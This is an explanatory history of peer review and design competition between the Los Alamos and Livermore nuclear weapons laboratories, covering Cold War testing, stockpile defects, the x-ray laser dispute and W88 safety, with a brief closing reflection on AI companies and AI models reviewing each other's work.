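# How Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's nuclear warheads, and what it suggests for AI

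## The two design laboratories and what peer review means between them

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, design the nuclear explosives in United States warheads. They compete for that work, and experts from each laboratory review the other's designs, calculations and yearly judgment of whether the warheads in service would still function. The arrangement goes back to 1952, when the government set up Livermore to give Los Alamos a competitor. Mutual review has mattered more since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing and the laboratories lost their most direct way of finding out who was right.

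### Who owns the laboratories, and who designs what

The federal government owns both laboratories, along with a third, Sandia National Laboratories, and pays contractors to run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for them. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists the operators. Triad National Security, a consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, runs Los Alamos. Battelle and the University of California also help run its rival, Livermore, in a consortium with Bechtel and other engineering firms. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. In October 2024 Los Alamos had about 12,800 permanent employees, Livermore 8,600 and Sandia 14,200.

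Congress funds both laboratories' weapons work through NNSA. The agency received $25.40 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $20.38 billion for weapons activities, and requested $32.80 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Those sums also support the factories that make warhead parts and the former test site in Nevada. The Department of Energy puts the whole workforce at about 60,000 people, mostly at eight sites. Los Alamos and Livermore therefore get their weapons money from the same agency, and when one is assigned a new warhead, the other does not get that work.

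Most public information about how the laboratories review each other comes from the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered. According to the report, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the radar and the arming and firing system, and fits the finished warhead to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Sandia began as a division of Los Alamos, became a separate organization in Albuquerque in 1949, and opened a branch beside the Livermore designers in 1956. This gave the country two complete teams during the Cold War, one in New Mexico and one in California, although both relied on the same Sandia groups in Albuquerque for many components.

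Each warhead type has one design laboratory responsible for its nuclear explosive package. Los Alamos is responsible for the W76 and W88, for example, and Livermore for the W80 and W87. Each year, the laboratory directors give the government a formal judgment on the stockpile, called the annual assessment. Much of the peer review contributes to this assessment.

### Why the nuclear explosive package is hard to check

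Sandia can test most of what it designs. It flies warheads on their real delivery systems with a mock package inside, and runs complete systems through environmental tests on the ground. The end of nuclear testing did little to hinder this work, and Sandia had moved away from relying on underground explosions before 1992.

Los Alamos and Livermore no longer run full trials of a nuclear explosive package, because such a trial is a nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official US count as 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992. These tests were often experiments. Designers predicted a result, and what happened was sometimes "strikingly different from the best predictions then available," according to a National Academies committee. A test showed whether a particular device had worked on a particular day, but people still had to work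 out why, and what would happen to the same design after thirty years in storage.

Since the moratorium, the laboratories have used the records of those old tests, along with experiments on individual materials and components and subcritical experiments, which examine weapon materials without producing any nuclear yield. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, and NNSA plans to reach about three a year by the end of the decade. President Trump's statements in October and November 2025 suggested that explosive tests might resume. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the president had meant "non-critical tests," which the Arms Control Association took to mean the subcritical experiments. In mid-December 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described any change of policy as unclear, and members of Congress asked NNSA about it at hearings in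 April and May 2026. Even if the policy changed, the official goal is to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, which is too late to help with a technical dispute this year.

Designers fill the gap with computer simulation, but "there is no perfect model" of a nuclear explosive package, as the National Academies committee put it. The physics is complicated and the theory is incomplete. A modeler has to choose a description of how the materials behave under conditions that are expensive or impossible to reproduce, then a numerical method for turning that description into code. Several choices are defensible at each step, and any of them can introduce a feature into the output that has no counterpart in the weapon. The weapon also changes as its materials age and the laboratories replace worn or obsolete parts with new ones that no nuclear test ever included.

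The laboratories express their confidence as a comparison of margin and uncertainty, and the core of the method is a ratio:

Q = M / U

M is the margin, the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure, and U is the uncertainty in that figure. In an invented example, a quantity has to reach 100 for a device to work, and the model predicts 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30 and the uncertainty is 10, so Q, the ratio M/U, is a comfortable 3. But if the model leaves out something important and the actual uncertainty is 40, Q falls to 0.75 and the device may well fail. The calculation can't show which value of U is right, so experts have to judge, which is why the National Academies committee described the method as relying strongly on peer review.

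A second design laboratory helps with this. Los Alamos and Livermore, at least in 2015, used different codes and different physics models, including different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If two teams start from different assumptions and get similar answers, both have some reason to trust the result. If the answers differ, at least one team has something wrong, and looking for the cause usually improves the models. Agreement is stronger evidence the more the teams' methods differ. If both teams use the same faulty data, they will share the error and agree on a wrong answer.

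### Review, competition and advice

People in the weapons program use "review" loosely, so the National Academies committee wrote its own definitions. Under its standard, a peer is independent of the work under review and could have done that work. Many activities called peer review meet only one of these conditions.

In-house review, which the committee called internal peer review, uses people from the same laboratory who do equivalent work but did not do the work being reviewed. They know the codes and the history, and they can look at a problem the same afternoon. They are competent, but their independence is weaker because they learned the trade from the same people as the designers, use the same tools and report up the same management chain.

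Inter-laboratory peer review brings in people who do equivalent work at another laboratory. Livermore reviews nuclear explosive packages designed at Los Alamos, and Los Alamos reviews those designed at Livermore. In some reviews, experts from one laboratory sit on a panel that examines the other's plans for refurbishing a warhead. In others, a team at one laboratory assesses the other's warhead from scratch with its own models. In a red team, members from all three laboratories look for serious flaws in an annual assessment and report to the director who has to sign it. Congress required red teams by law as part of the annual assessment, beginning in 2003.

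The committee was firm that design competition "is not a type of peer review," although the two look similar because the same two laboratories take part. In a competition, independent teams each produce a design for the same set of requirements, and the government chooses between them. Competition is meant to produce a better design, while peer review checks whether existing work is sound. Competing teams may also review each other's entries, but each team then stands to gain from its criticism of the other. The committee also distinguished full competitions, in which at least the winning design becomes a physical prototype, from design studies, which end with analysis and simulation. The laboratories held more than 50 formal competitions during the Cold War. Between the 1992 moratorium and the committee's report in 2015, they held design studies but no full competition for a nuclear explosive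 package.

The remaining category is advice from outside boards. Each laboratory has panels of academics, former officials, military officers and industry people, who meet one to four times a year and report to senior managers or to the contractor's governing board. The government also consults JASON, a group of independent scientists, on technical questions. These advisers can be entirely independent and very able, and they sometimes notice what specialists have missed. But most of them could not have designed the weapon, so in the National Academies committee's terms they are subject-matter experts rather than peers. The yearly review by Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, is a borderline case because it includes retired weapon designers as well as retired military officers. The committee judged that it lacks the technical depth of a true peer review,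 though committee members who had worked on it thought it very valuable.

Each laboratory told the committee that it takes part in roughly 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science in a typical year. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of these are entirely in-house. About a quarter include participants from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and about a quarter include participants from outside it. The laboratories counted in different ways, so these figures are only approximate, but they do show that colleagues review a designer's work far more often than rivals do.

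### Why each design laboratory has only one full peer

In most of science, results are published and anyone with the training can challenge them, so authors don't choose who finds their mistakes. Because warhead designs are secret, they can't be checked this way. An outside expert needs a security clearance to see the details. Every member of the National Academies committee held one, and the committee met in classified sessions when the discussion required it.

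People learn to design nuclear weapons at Los Alamos or Livermore, on classified codes, from others who learned it there. No university teaches the design of nuclear explosive packages as an open subject, and no private company sells them, so a security clearance alone does not make someone a weapon designer. Before 1992, designers also learned by seeing their predictions fail in nuclear tests in Nevada. In 2015, the National Academies committee expected the number of scientists and engineers at the two laboratories with hands-on experience of design and nuclear testing to reach zero "in the next decade or so," which is about now.

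This leaves a very small pool of reviewers. In the United States, only Livermore has people who can repeat a Los Alamos designer's entire analysis with different tools and under a different director. The United Kingdom's Atomic Weapons Establishment widens the pool slightly by sending experts to some American reviews.

Sandia gives some idea of how peer review works at a laboratory without a counterpart, since no other American institution matches its range in non-nuclear weapon components. When the National Academies committee visited in 2014, it found that outside technical experts only occasionally took part in Sandia's reviews of components and subsystems, and it thought the lack of a counterpart might be part of the reason. This is less of a problem for Sandia than it would be for a design laboratory, because Sandia can test its parts.

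The committee said real competition between the Cold War laboratories was possible because their expertise overlapped and their technical approaches differed. Peer review also needs both. Without the overlap, Livermore could not follow a Los Alamos calculation closely enough to find an error, and without a different approach, it would be likely to repeat the error. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, since the easiest way for two groups to understand each other is to share data, software and staff, which tends to make their approaches more alike.

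### What the arrangement might teach

A rival may review work more sharply than a colleague would. The National Academies committee warned that a panel made up only of insiders may be too close to a program to see its subtle weaknesses. But the committee could point to few reviews of any kind that had led to a major change of course, and it suspected that much of the benefit comes beforehand, when designers redo their calculations for the reviewers and catch their own mistakes. If so, a demanding colleague might do nearly as much good as a competitor.

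The moratorium on nuclear testing ended the experiments that used to settle arguments between the laboratories. It also led some people to ask why the country should keep paying for two. Later, pressure to cooperate and share tools raised the possibility that the laboratories would stay separate in name while their methods became increasingly alike.

The companies that build the most capable AI models are also rivals with secrets, and since 2025 some of them have tested each other's models. AI models now also review the work of other AI models. Whether the experience of Los Alamos and Livermore applies to AI depends on these reviewers having the competence, access and independence that the two laboratories took decades to build.

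## 1952 to 1992, when nuclear tests settled the argument

### Why the government wanted a second laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, sooner than American experts expected. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, wanted the United States to respond by building a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible, and thought Los Alamos was not doing enough. He and his allies in the Air Force campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. Their main opponents were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons.

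Teller's complaint was arguably unfair. In *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998), a history of the Los Alamos hydrogen bomb project, Fitzpatrick called the project's central calculation the most difficult problem in postwar physics. The laboratory was also short of the people and computers needed for it.

The usual history of Livermore is about this quarrel. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, considered that history partisan and incomplete, and gave more weight to the site and staff already available to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. In 1950 the AEC had approved Lawrence's plan for a giant particle accelerator to make weapons material, and a contractor was building the prototype at a disused naval air station in Livermore. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the AEC gave up on it in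 1952, but the project had left the AEC with a suitable site for a laboratory. A group of young Berkeley physicists had also used the site, with great success, to prepare measurements for a Los Alamos test in 1951. When an AEC commissioner approached Lawrence about a second laboratory in December 1951, Lawrence could propose a cheap expansion of the work already at Livermore. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that this had helped to change their minds.

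The new laboratory opened in September 1952 under Herbert York, who was in his early thirties, with a projected budget of $600,000 and 123 people, about 50 of whom were still in Berkeley. Livermore was meant to compete with Los Alamos by pursuing deliberately different designs, which the National Academies committee saw as a way to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. In 1952 this was still mostly a hope. In York's first planning document, Livermore's main role was to support Los Alamos with measurements, and Hacker found that neither the university nor the AEC took much interest in a formal mission statement.

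### Failed tests, then Polaris

Livermore's designers were novices, and they tried to rework ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. They fired their first device, Ruth, on March 31, 1953. The explosion was so weak that it left more than half of its 300-foot steel tower standing. A second device, Ray, failed eleven days later. Livermore's own history repeats a legend that the team put Ray on a 100-foot tower to make sure the tower would disappear. In 1954 the laboratory's first thermonuclear test produced 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton.

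Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful about Livermore's first two failures, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article published by Los Alamos. But the failures did little harm to Livermore's funding. By September 1954 its staff had grown to well over a thousand and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million.

Two years later, at a Navy summer study on Nobska Point in Massachusetts, Teller made the promise that established Livermore's reputation. The Navy was planning submarines that would enter service in 1965, each carrying four very large missiles. Teller said that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead light enough for a much smaller missile. As Teller remembered it, everyone else at the meeting, including the Los Alamos representatives, said this could not be done in the near future, and his colleagues at Livermore were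 appalled to hear what they had to deliver.

Livermore tested designs in Nevada in 1957 and in the Pacific in 1958, and the results showed that Teller was right. The Navy deployed the first Polaris missiles in 1960, with Livermore's W47 warhead. In May 1962 a submarine launched a Polaris with a live warhead, which exploded as planned. The two laboratories had disagreed about what was technically possible, and a few explosions settled the question without anybody having to weigh their arguments.

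### Why the laboratories developed differently

Los Alamos and Livermore had essentially the same mission but pursued it differently. In *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Francis (1995) attributed the laboratories' strategies to military demand for nuclear weapons, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's role as the "second lab."

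The armed services wanted many kinds of nuclear weapon, so there was room for two suppliers. In the early 1950s Los Alamos was occupied with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force. The Army wanted nuclear artillery shells, and the Air Force was also considering nuclear antiaircraft missiles, so Livermore worked on small weapons, where it could find customers without repeating Los Alamos's work. Congress also gave Livermore some political protection. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) resisted a second laboratory, Teller had taken the campaign for one to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, and lawmakers continued to favor competition after Livermore was founded.

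Being the second laboratory probably also encouraged Livermore to take risks. It would have had trouble justifying its existence if it had only built slightly better versions of Los Alamos weapons, and York's team committed itself to being a "new ideas" laboratory. Los Alamos already had a reputation and orders to fill, so it had less reason to risk working on a warhead like the W47.

The rule against duplication mattered most for peer review. It encouraged the laboratories to develop different methods, which later made each of them useful as a check on the other. But it also discouraged the most direct way to check a calculation, which is for a second team to repeat it. Livermore's job was to offer the military an alternative to a Los Alamos design, while Los Alamos was mostly responsible for finding out whether its own design was sound.

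### How a design competition ran

A competition started with a military requirement. The Defense Department wrote a list of "military characteristics" for each new warhead, and *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives their order of priority. Nuclear safety came first, then size and weight, then safety against scattering plutonium in an accident. Operational reliability was fourth, ahead of explosive yield, economical use of nuclear materials and simplicity of operation. If two requirements conflicted, designers had to satisfy the higher-ranked one while giving up as little as possible of the other. In 1982 the department added that warheads should last well in storage and be easy to reproduce, but it did not rank this goal.

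The military and the laboratories then studied whether a warhead could meet the requirement and what compromises in the missile or aircraft it would require. Each laboratory proposed its own design with its neighboring Sandia staff, using its calculations and earlier tests of experimental devices.

After the government chose a proposal, the winning team engineered and built a prototype and tested it in a nuclear explosion. First tests usually went well, because designers started from familiar technology and left generous safety margins. Results were more likely to fall short of predictions later, when those margins shrank as the designers fitted the device to its missile, added safety and security features, and tested it at extreme temperatures. The factories then began production, usually with small changes from the tested version. Finally, the laboratory might explode a finished warhead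 in Nevada to check that the production version worked.

The National Academies committee credited the more than 50 formal Cold War competitions with much smaller and lighter warheads, which made submarine missiles practical, and with safer explosives. It also thought that building and testing prototypes had improved the judgment of everyone who took part.

The committee put the number of American nuclear tests from 1945 to 1992 at 1,032, 815 of them underground, using the count of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors nuclear explosions worldwide. That count leaves out the British tests held jointly in Nevada, which may explain most of the difference from the official US total of 1,054. There were only a few dozen designs to check, but many of the tests were experiments, and a given warhead usually went through fewer than ten tests during its development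 and service, according to Miller and colleagues.

### Rivals seldom reviewed each other's work

During the testing years, the laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally. The National Academies committee found that this peer review was less frequent and less formal than in 2015, and that it happened especially after a test had failed, when the laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together. In the one example the committee names of a rival's critique, Los Alamos showed that Livermore's concept for an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was infeasible.

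Tests made review less necessary. A laboratory that doubted its own design could often explode it to see whether it worked, without asking a competitor to look for mistakes. Rivalry between the laboratories probably discouraged review too. Bartman recounts that in the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Teller was more relaxed about the rivalry and, commenting on a dispute in the 1970s, said that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest."

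Day to day, designers relied on in-house review. Miller and colleagues described how younger designers at Livermore took their simulations and their readings of test data to senior colleagues, who questioned and confirmed them. The senior designers were good at this because they had watched many predictions succeed or fail in tests in Nevada. Later tests also exposed some of what the reviewers had missed.

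### The defects that appeared after deployment

In March 1987, six members of Congress wrote to Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, about a proposed ban on nuclear testing. They asked for Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to study whether past problems with warheads showed that the country needed nuclear tests to find or fix such problems, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and rebuilding old warheads would be enough. Batzel agreed, and had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report on the same questions. Livermore produced both reports that October, and they reached opposite conclusions.

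Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso counted 15 designs deployed since 1958 that had needed nuclear tests once they were in the stockpile or about to enter it. The list included six of Livermore's 16 designs and nine of Los Alamos's 25, a little over a third at each laboratory. Nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of the cases. In every case, they wrote, the experts had believed that the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile.

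The W52, a Los Alamos warhead for an Army missile, is the clearest example of misplaced confidence. In 1959, two accidents with its chemical explosive killed six people, so the laboratory switched to a safer one. The United States and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, so Los Alamos checked the new design with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident that they did not test the warhead promptly when the moratorium ended, and the W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they finally tested it, its yield was a fraction of what they expected, too small for military use. They had a new design working within three months.

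Two decades later, better computers had not removed the risk. The W80, another Los Alamos design, had passed nuclear tests and extensive non-nuclear tests, including some at low temperature. Just before deployment, the laboratory ran a nuclear test at the coldest temperature the warhead might experience in service, and the warhead largely failed. A modified version passed. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that designers still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation from first principles. The failure prompted cold tests of other warheads, and one of these tests revealed a milder form of the same weakness in the B61 bomb, also from Los Alamos.

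Livermore's celebrated W47 had a worse problem. Its designers could not make the warhead safe enough against accidental explosion before the moratorium began, so they added a mechanical safety device. Such devices had worked in other weapons, but corrosion prevented many of those in the W47 from arming fully. Samples from the stockpile indicated that a large and growing share of the warheads would be duds. The W47's live launch in 1962 had gone perfectly, but that one test could not show how many of the other warheads would work.

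In another group of cases, the rival laboratories had made the same mistake about ageing. Designers knew how fast the radioactive materials in a warhead decayed, but they misjudged how much this would affect its performance. Nuclear tests revealed the error when aged examples of Livermore's W45 and Los Alamos's B43 each gave about half the expected yield. The problem affected seven of the 15 designs on the list, six from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. Miller and colleagues called it a "common-mode problem," meaning a single cause that can disable many different weapons.

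### How Miller and Kidder read the record

Miller and colleagues argued that these cases showed the country could not maintain a reliable stockpile without nuclear tests. They rejected the claim that the faulty weapons had simply not been "thoroughly tested," because no laboratory could afford to test a warhead under every condition it might meet. They acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but argued that the fixes had depended on people with test experience. Without new tests, they expected that expertise to start declining, perhaps within three to five years. A scientific advisory committee to the University of California, which managed both laboratories, also concluded that tests had been necessary to keep confidence from falling.

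In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder reviewed 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited, and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the weapons then in service. Kidder found the existing warheads robust enough that the country could rebuild them when they wore out and trust the copies without nuclear tests. Kidder recommended that the government secure the materials needed for rebuilding and fund a program to prepare for a test ban.

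The two reports disagreed most sharply about whether a rebuilt warhead would be an exact copy. Miller and colleagues thought exact copies were impossible because suppliers close, materials vary from batch to batch and no specification records everything that matters. They pointed to Livermore's W68, a submarine warhead whose explosive was decomposing. The laboratory rebuilt it with a more stable explosive that it had already tested in an earlier version of the same warhead. The rebuild included other changes, some made because the original suppliers had gone out of business. The rebuilt W68 gave a lower yield than expected, and nobody could explain why.

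The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, drew a different lesson from such cases in *No Serious Problems*, arguing that serious trouble had come from untested design changes and that the laboratories should stop changing designs. The W52 fits this argument very well, but the W68 fits it less well because some of its changes had to be made.

Much of the historical record favors Kidder. Many of the cases date from the moratorium or the years just after it, and Miller and colleagues agreed that the laboratories had long ago solved the ageing problem and were much less likely to have another like it. Their list also includes some deliberate decisions. Livermore deployed the W79 artillery shell with a simpler design while it worked on a better one, and Los Alamos redesigned the B61 largely to meet new safety and security standards. Of the more recent surprises, the W80 failed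 before it entered the stockpile, and the W68's reduced yield was still acceptable. But these surprises happened to experienced designers with modern tools, and some were still unexplained in 1987. This is a good reason to doubt that the designers knew the limits of their own knowledge, which was Miller's central point.

Both sides also had something at stake. Miller and colleagues worked for a laboratory that wanted to continue testing, and Kidder was dissenting from its position. They still disagreed ten years later, after testing had stopped. In 1997, a US Senate hearing that dealt with the test ban treaty reprinted Miller's report, and Kidder argued in *Nature* for rebuilding proven weapons. His article is included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*.

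### What this says about review before deployment

Whichever side was right about the test ban, these cases give reason to doubt in-house review. All of these weapons came from laboratories full of people with test experience, and Miller and colleagues thought critical review of each design was one of the main reasons predictions were so often right. Yet over a third of the designs needed more nuclear tests to resolve a problem. Miller and colleagues credited nuclear tests, routine inspection of stored warheads and new analysis of old data with revealing the problems. They described no case in which reviewers from the other laboratory found the fault.

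Rivals rarely had the chance to review a weapon before deployment, so this doesn't show that they were poor reviewers. The list also includes only mistakes that survived until a weapon was in service or nearly so. It leaves out any that a colleague caught at the design stage, so it can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers found.

A rival's review might have helped more with the W52 than with the other warheads. Livermore would probably have missed the ageing problem in a Los Alamos warhead, because one of its own warheads had the same problem. A Los Alamos reviewer might also have missed the problem with the W47's safety device, since similar devices had worked elsewhere. But the W52's designers had changed the explosive without a nuclear test, and testing had been legal again for months by the time the Army received the warhead. A reviewer with no stake in the design would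 have needed only the authority to insist on a test first, not better physics than the designers had. Reviewers lost that option when testing ended in 1992.

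## Two Cold War disputes in which one laboratory judged the other

The laboratories seldom judged each other's weapons, but they did so twice in the last decade of the Cold War. Los Alamos scientists questioned Livermore's x-ray laser, and Livermore scientists reportedly questioned the safety of the Los Alamos W88 warhead. The National Academies committee wrote that Los Alamos had shown the laser to be infeasible, and Washington Monthly wrote that Livermore had been wrong about the W88. Both accounts are a few sentences long, and official documents from the time don't fully support either.

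### What Livermore claimed for the x-ray laser

The x-ray laser was a device for turning part of a nuclear explosion's energy into x-ray beams, which might destroy missiles in flight. It became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Livermore called its first version Excalibur and set a goal for the beam's brightness. In 1984, calculations on a different idea led to Super-Excalibur, which had a much higher brightness goal and existed mainly on paper.

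Edward Teller promoted the laser to senior officials, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later examined his claims. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, in December 1983 that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the program was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that one Super-Excalibur laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet tested the Super-Excalibur concept in a nuclear explosion. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist and protégé of Teller, told the director of the CIA how much laser energy the tests had produced.

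### Who found the fault in the measurements

These claims depended on instruments that had to record a very short pulse of x-rays close to a nuclear explosion. The pulse was so intense that it disturbed the instrument measuring its power. Soon after the December 1983 test, the Livermore physicist George Maenchen warned in a memo that parts of the instrument might glow when heated and that this glow could be mistaken for laser light. Without a separate calibration, nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser.

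In August 1984, Los Alamos scientists added an x-ray laser to one of their own nuclear tests, measured its output in a different way, and saw little or no laser light. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos then wrote to George Miller at Livermore that he doubted the laser had been shown to exist. After Livermore reported a great success in March 1985, Los Alamos physicists checked the calibration in another test and found that the instrument did produce a false signal. An internal Livermore review that June and a JASON review in September also found serious problems.

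GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) credited Livermore's own scientists with raising the questions about the data. The auditors interviewed all the reviewers and critics named in a newspaper article about the dispute, and described them as "program participants or peer reviewers" offering constructive criticism. The interviewees generally supported the research but agreed that there were problems to solve. None of them denied that the device had produced laser light, so Robinson's doubt went further than theirs.

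Someone at Livermore had already noticed the problem, but Los Alamos added a second measurement by a different method, which was harder to dismiss than a colleague's memo. Los Alamos had been less skeptical earlier. In May 1984, three months before their own test cast doubt on the laser, its staff helped Livermore and Sandia prepare a plan for the program. The plan indicated that Excalibur could reach its brightness goal within "the foreseeable future," the phrase GAO used in place of the classified date.

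### Livermore's answer, and the later tests

Livermore partly accepted the criticism. It presented its results to the SDI office in June 1985, then returned in July with revised figures, according to GAO. It also changed some instruments, but refused a Los Alamos suggestion to design a new sensor before the next test because that would have caused a delay of about six months and political trouble for the program. That November, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* criticized Livermore for going ahead with a $30 million test despite other government scientists' warnings about a key instrument. GAO saw no need for a delay, but gave its detailed assessment only in a classified briefing.

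Livermore held the test in December 1985 with a modified instrument and found that the laser produced at most a tenth of the output that theory required. A test in 1986 appeared to show that the beam could be focused, but another in 1987 showed that this result was wrong. In 1988 the government stopped developing the laser as a weapon.

The critics were right about the measurements, but the Los Alamos findings of 1984 and 1985 didn't justify calling the laser "infeasible". Those findings showed mainly that Livermore's evidence was unreliable. Livermore's own later tests were stronger evidence that the laser was too weak.

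### What Livermore's critics could say

Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for Livermore's x-ray laser program, objected to Teller's claims from the start. After Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff drafted his own, saying that the laser was not ready for engineering and many questions about its physics remained open. After Teller's letter to Nitze, Woodruff drafted another, in which he called a weapon like the one Teller described "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither.

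Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist." Batzel did not object to Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze, but thought Woodruff should not ask an arms negotiator for money. Woodruff did get his views to both Keyworth and Nitze. In January 1984 he wrote in a memorandum to Keyworth and other officials that the program needed more data before anyone could judge whether an x-ray laser weapon was feasible. He met Keyworth briefly the next month. A year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, but left him nothing in writing. He never reached the CIA director or Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had also received a letter from Teller.

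Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. In a grievance letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he wrote that staying on would have "lent my personal technical credibility" to claims he thought were wrong. He also said Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's position. A spokesman for the University of California, which ran the laboratory, said Batzel's position was that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist but only the director could speak for Livermore.

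Teller seems to have felt freer to talk. Two weeks after the test of March 1985, he ran into the reporter Robert Scheer at San Jose airport and implied that the secret experiment had succeeded, as Scheer recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*

GAO's findings make Woodruff's case less clear-cut. In the January 1984 memorandum, Woodruff had described two of the three disputed quantities as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." He and other managers also began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal soon after Teller's letters of December 1984. But GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard of comparison and did not try to determine whether they were correct. The similarities show that others at Livermore shared Teller's optimism, but leave open whether it was justified.

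The Department of Energy asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate Woodruff's charges. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves. The officials who had heard the claims told Foster they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but added that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing.

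In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington said at Livermore that Woodruff's criticism was damaging the laboratory. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He added that he put his money on Teller.

Los Alamos scientists did not need Batzel's permission to disagree with Livermore, and they had their own tests to support them. These were probably bigger advantages than any difference in expertise. But the laser was secret, so they could not publish a technical rebuttal, and Robinson complained to Livermore rather than publicly. Outsiders still benefited from the rivalry. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied both laboratories, told Washington Monthly that his best way to learn what was wrong with a big Livermore project was to ask people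 at Los Alamos.

Los Alamos also had little to lose if the laser failed. In fiscal year 1986 the Defense Department gave the weapons laboratories an extra $38 million, of which $20 million went to Livermore's x-ray laser. GAO found that only a small part of the other $18 million was for x-ray laser work at Los Alamos and Sandia. Los Alamos was working on its own nuclear missile-defense weapons too. These interests were a reason to check its criticism of the laser, but the later tests supported the criticism.

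### The safety of the W88

The W88 is a Los Alamos warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. The laboratories had competed to make it small, and in 1983 officials chose a design with a conventional chemical explosive. An alternative, insensitive high explosive, is much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash but heavier for the same energy. Officials judged its safety advantage almost insignificant on a submarine missile because the Navy handles and deploys these missiles in isolated places.

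According to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88 at the end of the Cold War, concluded "wrongly as it turned out" that the warhead was unsafe, and advised against building it. People at Los Alamos took this as an insult. The claim that Livermore was wrong rests on this one article, which gives no source for the story and doesn't explain how anyone had shown the error.

Others shared Livermore's worry about warhead safety. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that Energy Department investigators had found that the W88 might scatter radioactive material or even detonate if the missile's propellant caught fire. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88 was safe when properly deployed and met all current safety standards for nuclear explosives (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, 1990). The directors of all three laboratories testified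 to the Senate that week, but they were mainly concerned about an Air Force missile carried on bombers. Investigators had also found a safety fault in Livermore's W79 artillery shell.

Congress asked a panel of three physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, the former Livermore director who had investigated Woodruff's complaint, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Their full unclassified report is the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), and an extract appeared separately as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990).

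The Drell panel said that the W88's design choices "raise safety questions," but did not call the warhead unsafe. The warheads sit around the missile's third-stage motor, which contains a propellant that can detonate. If an accident during loading set off the motor, it might also set off the chemical explosive in a warhead, which could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. The panel asked for more data on "how well, or whether" the missile and warhead met modern safety standards. In December 1990, it could not confirm either Livermore's reported judgment or Cheney's assurance.

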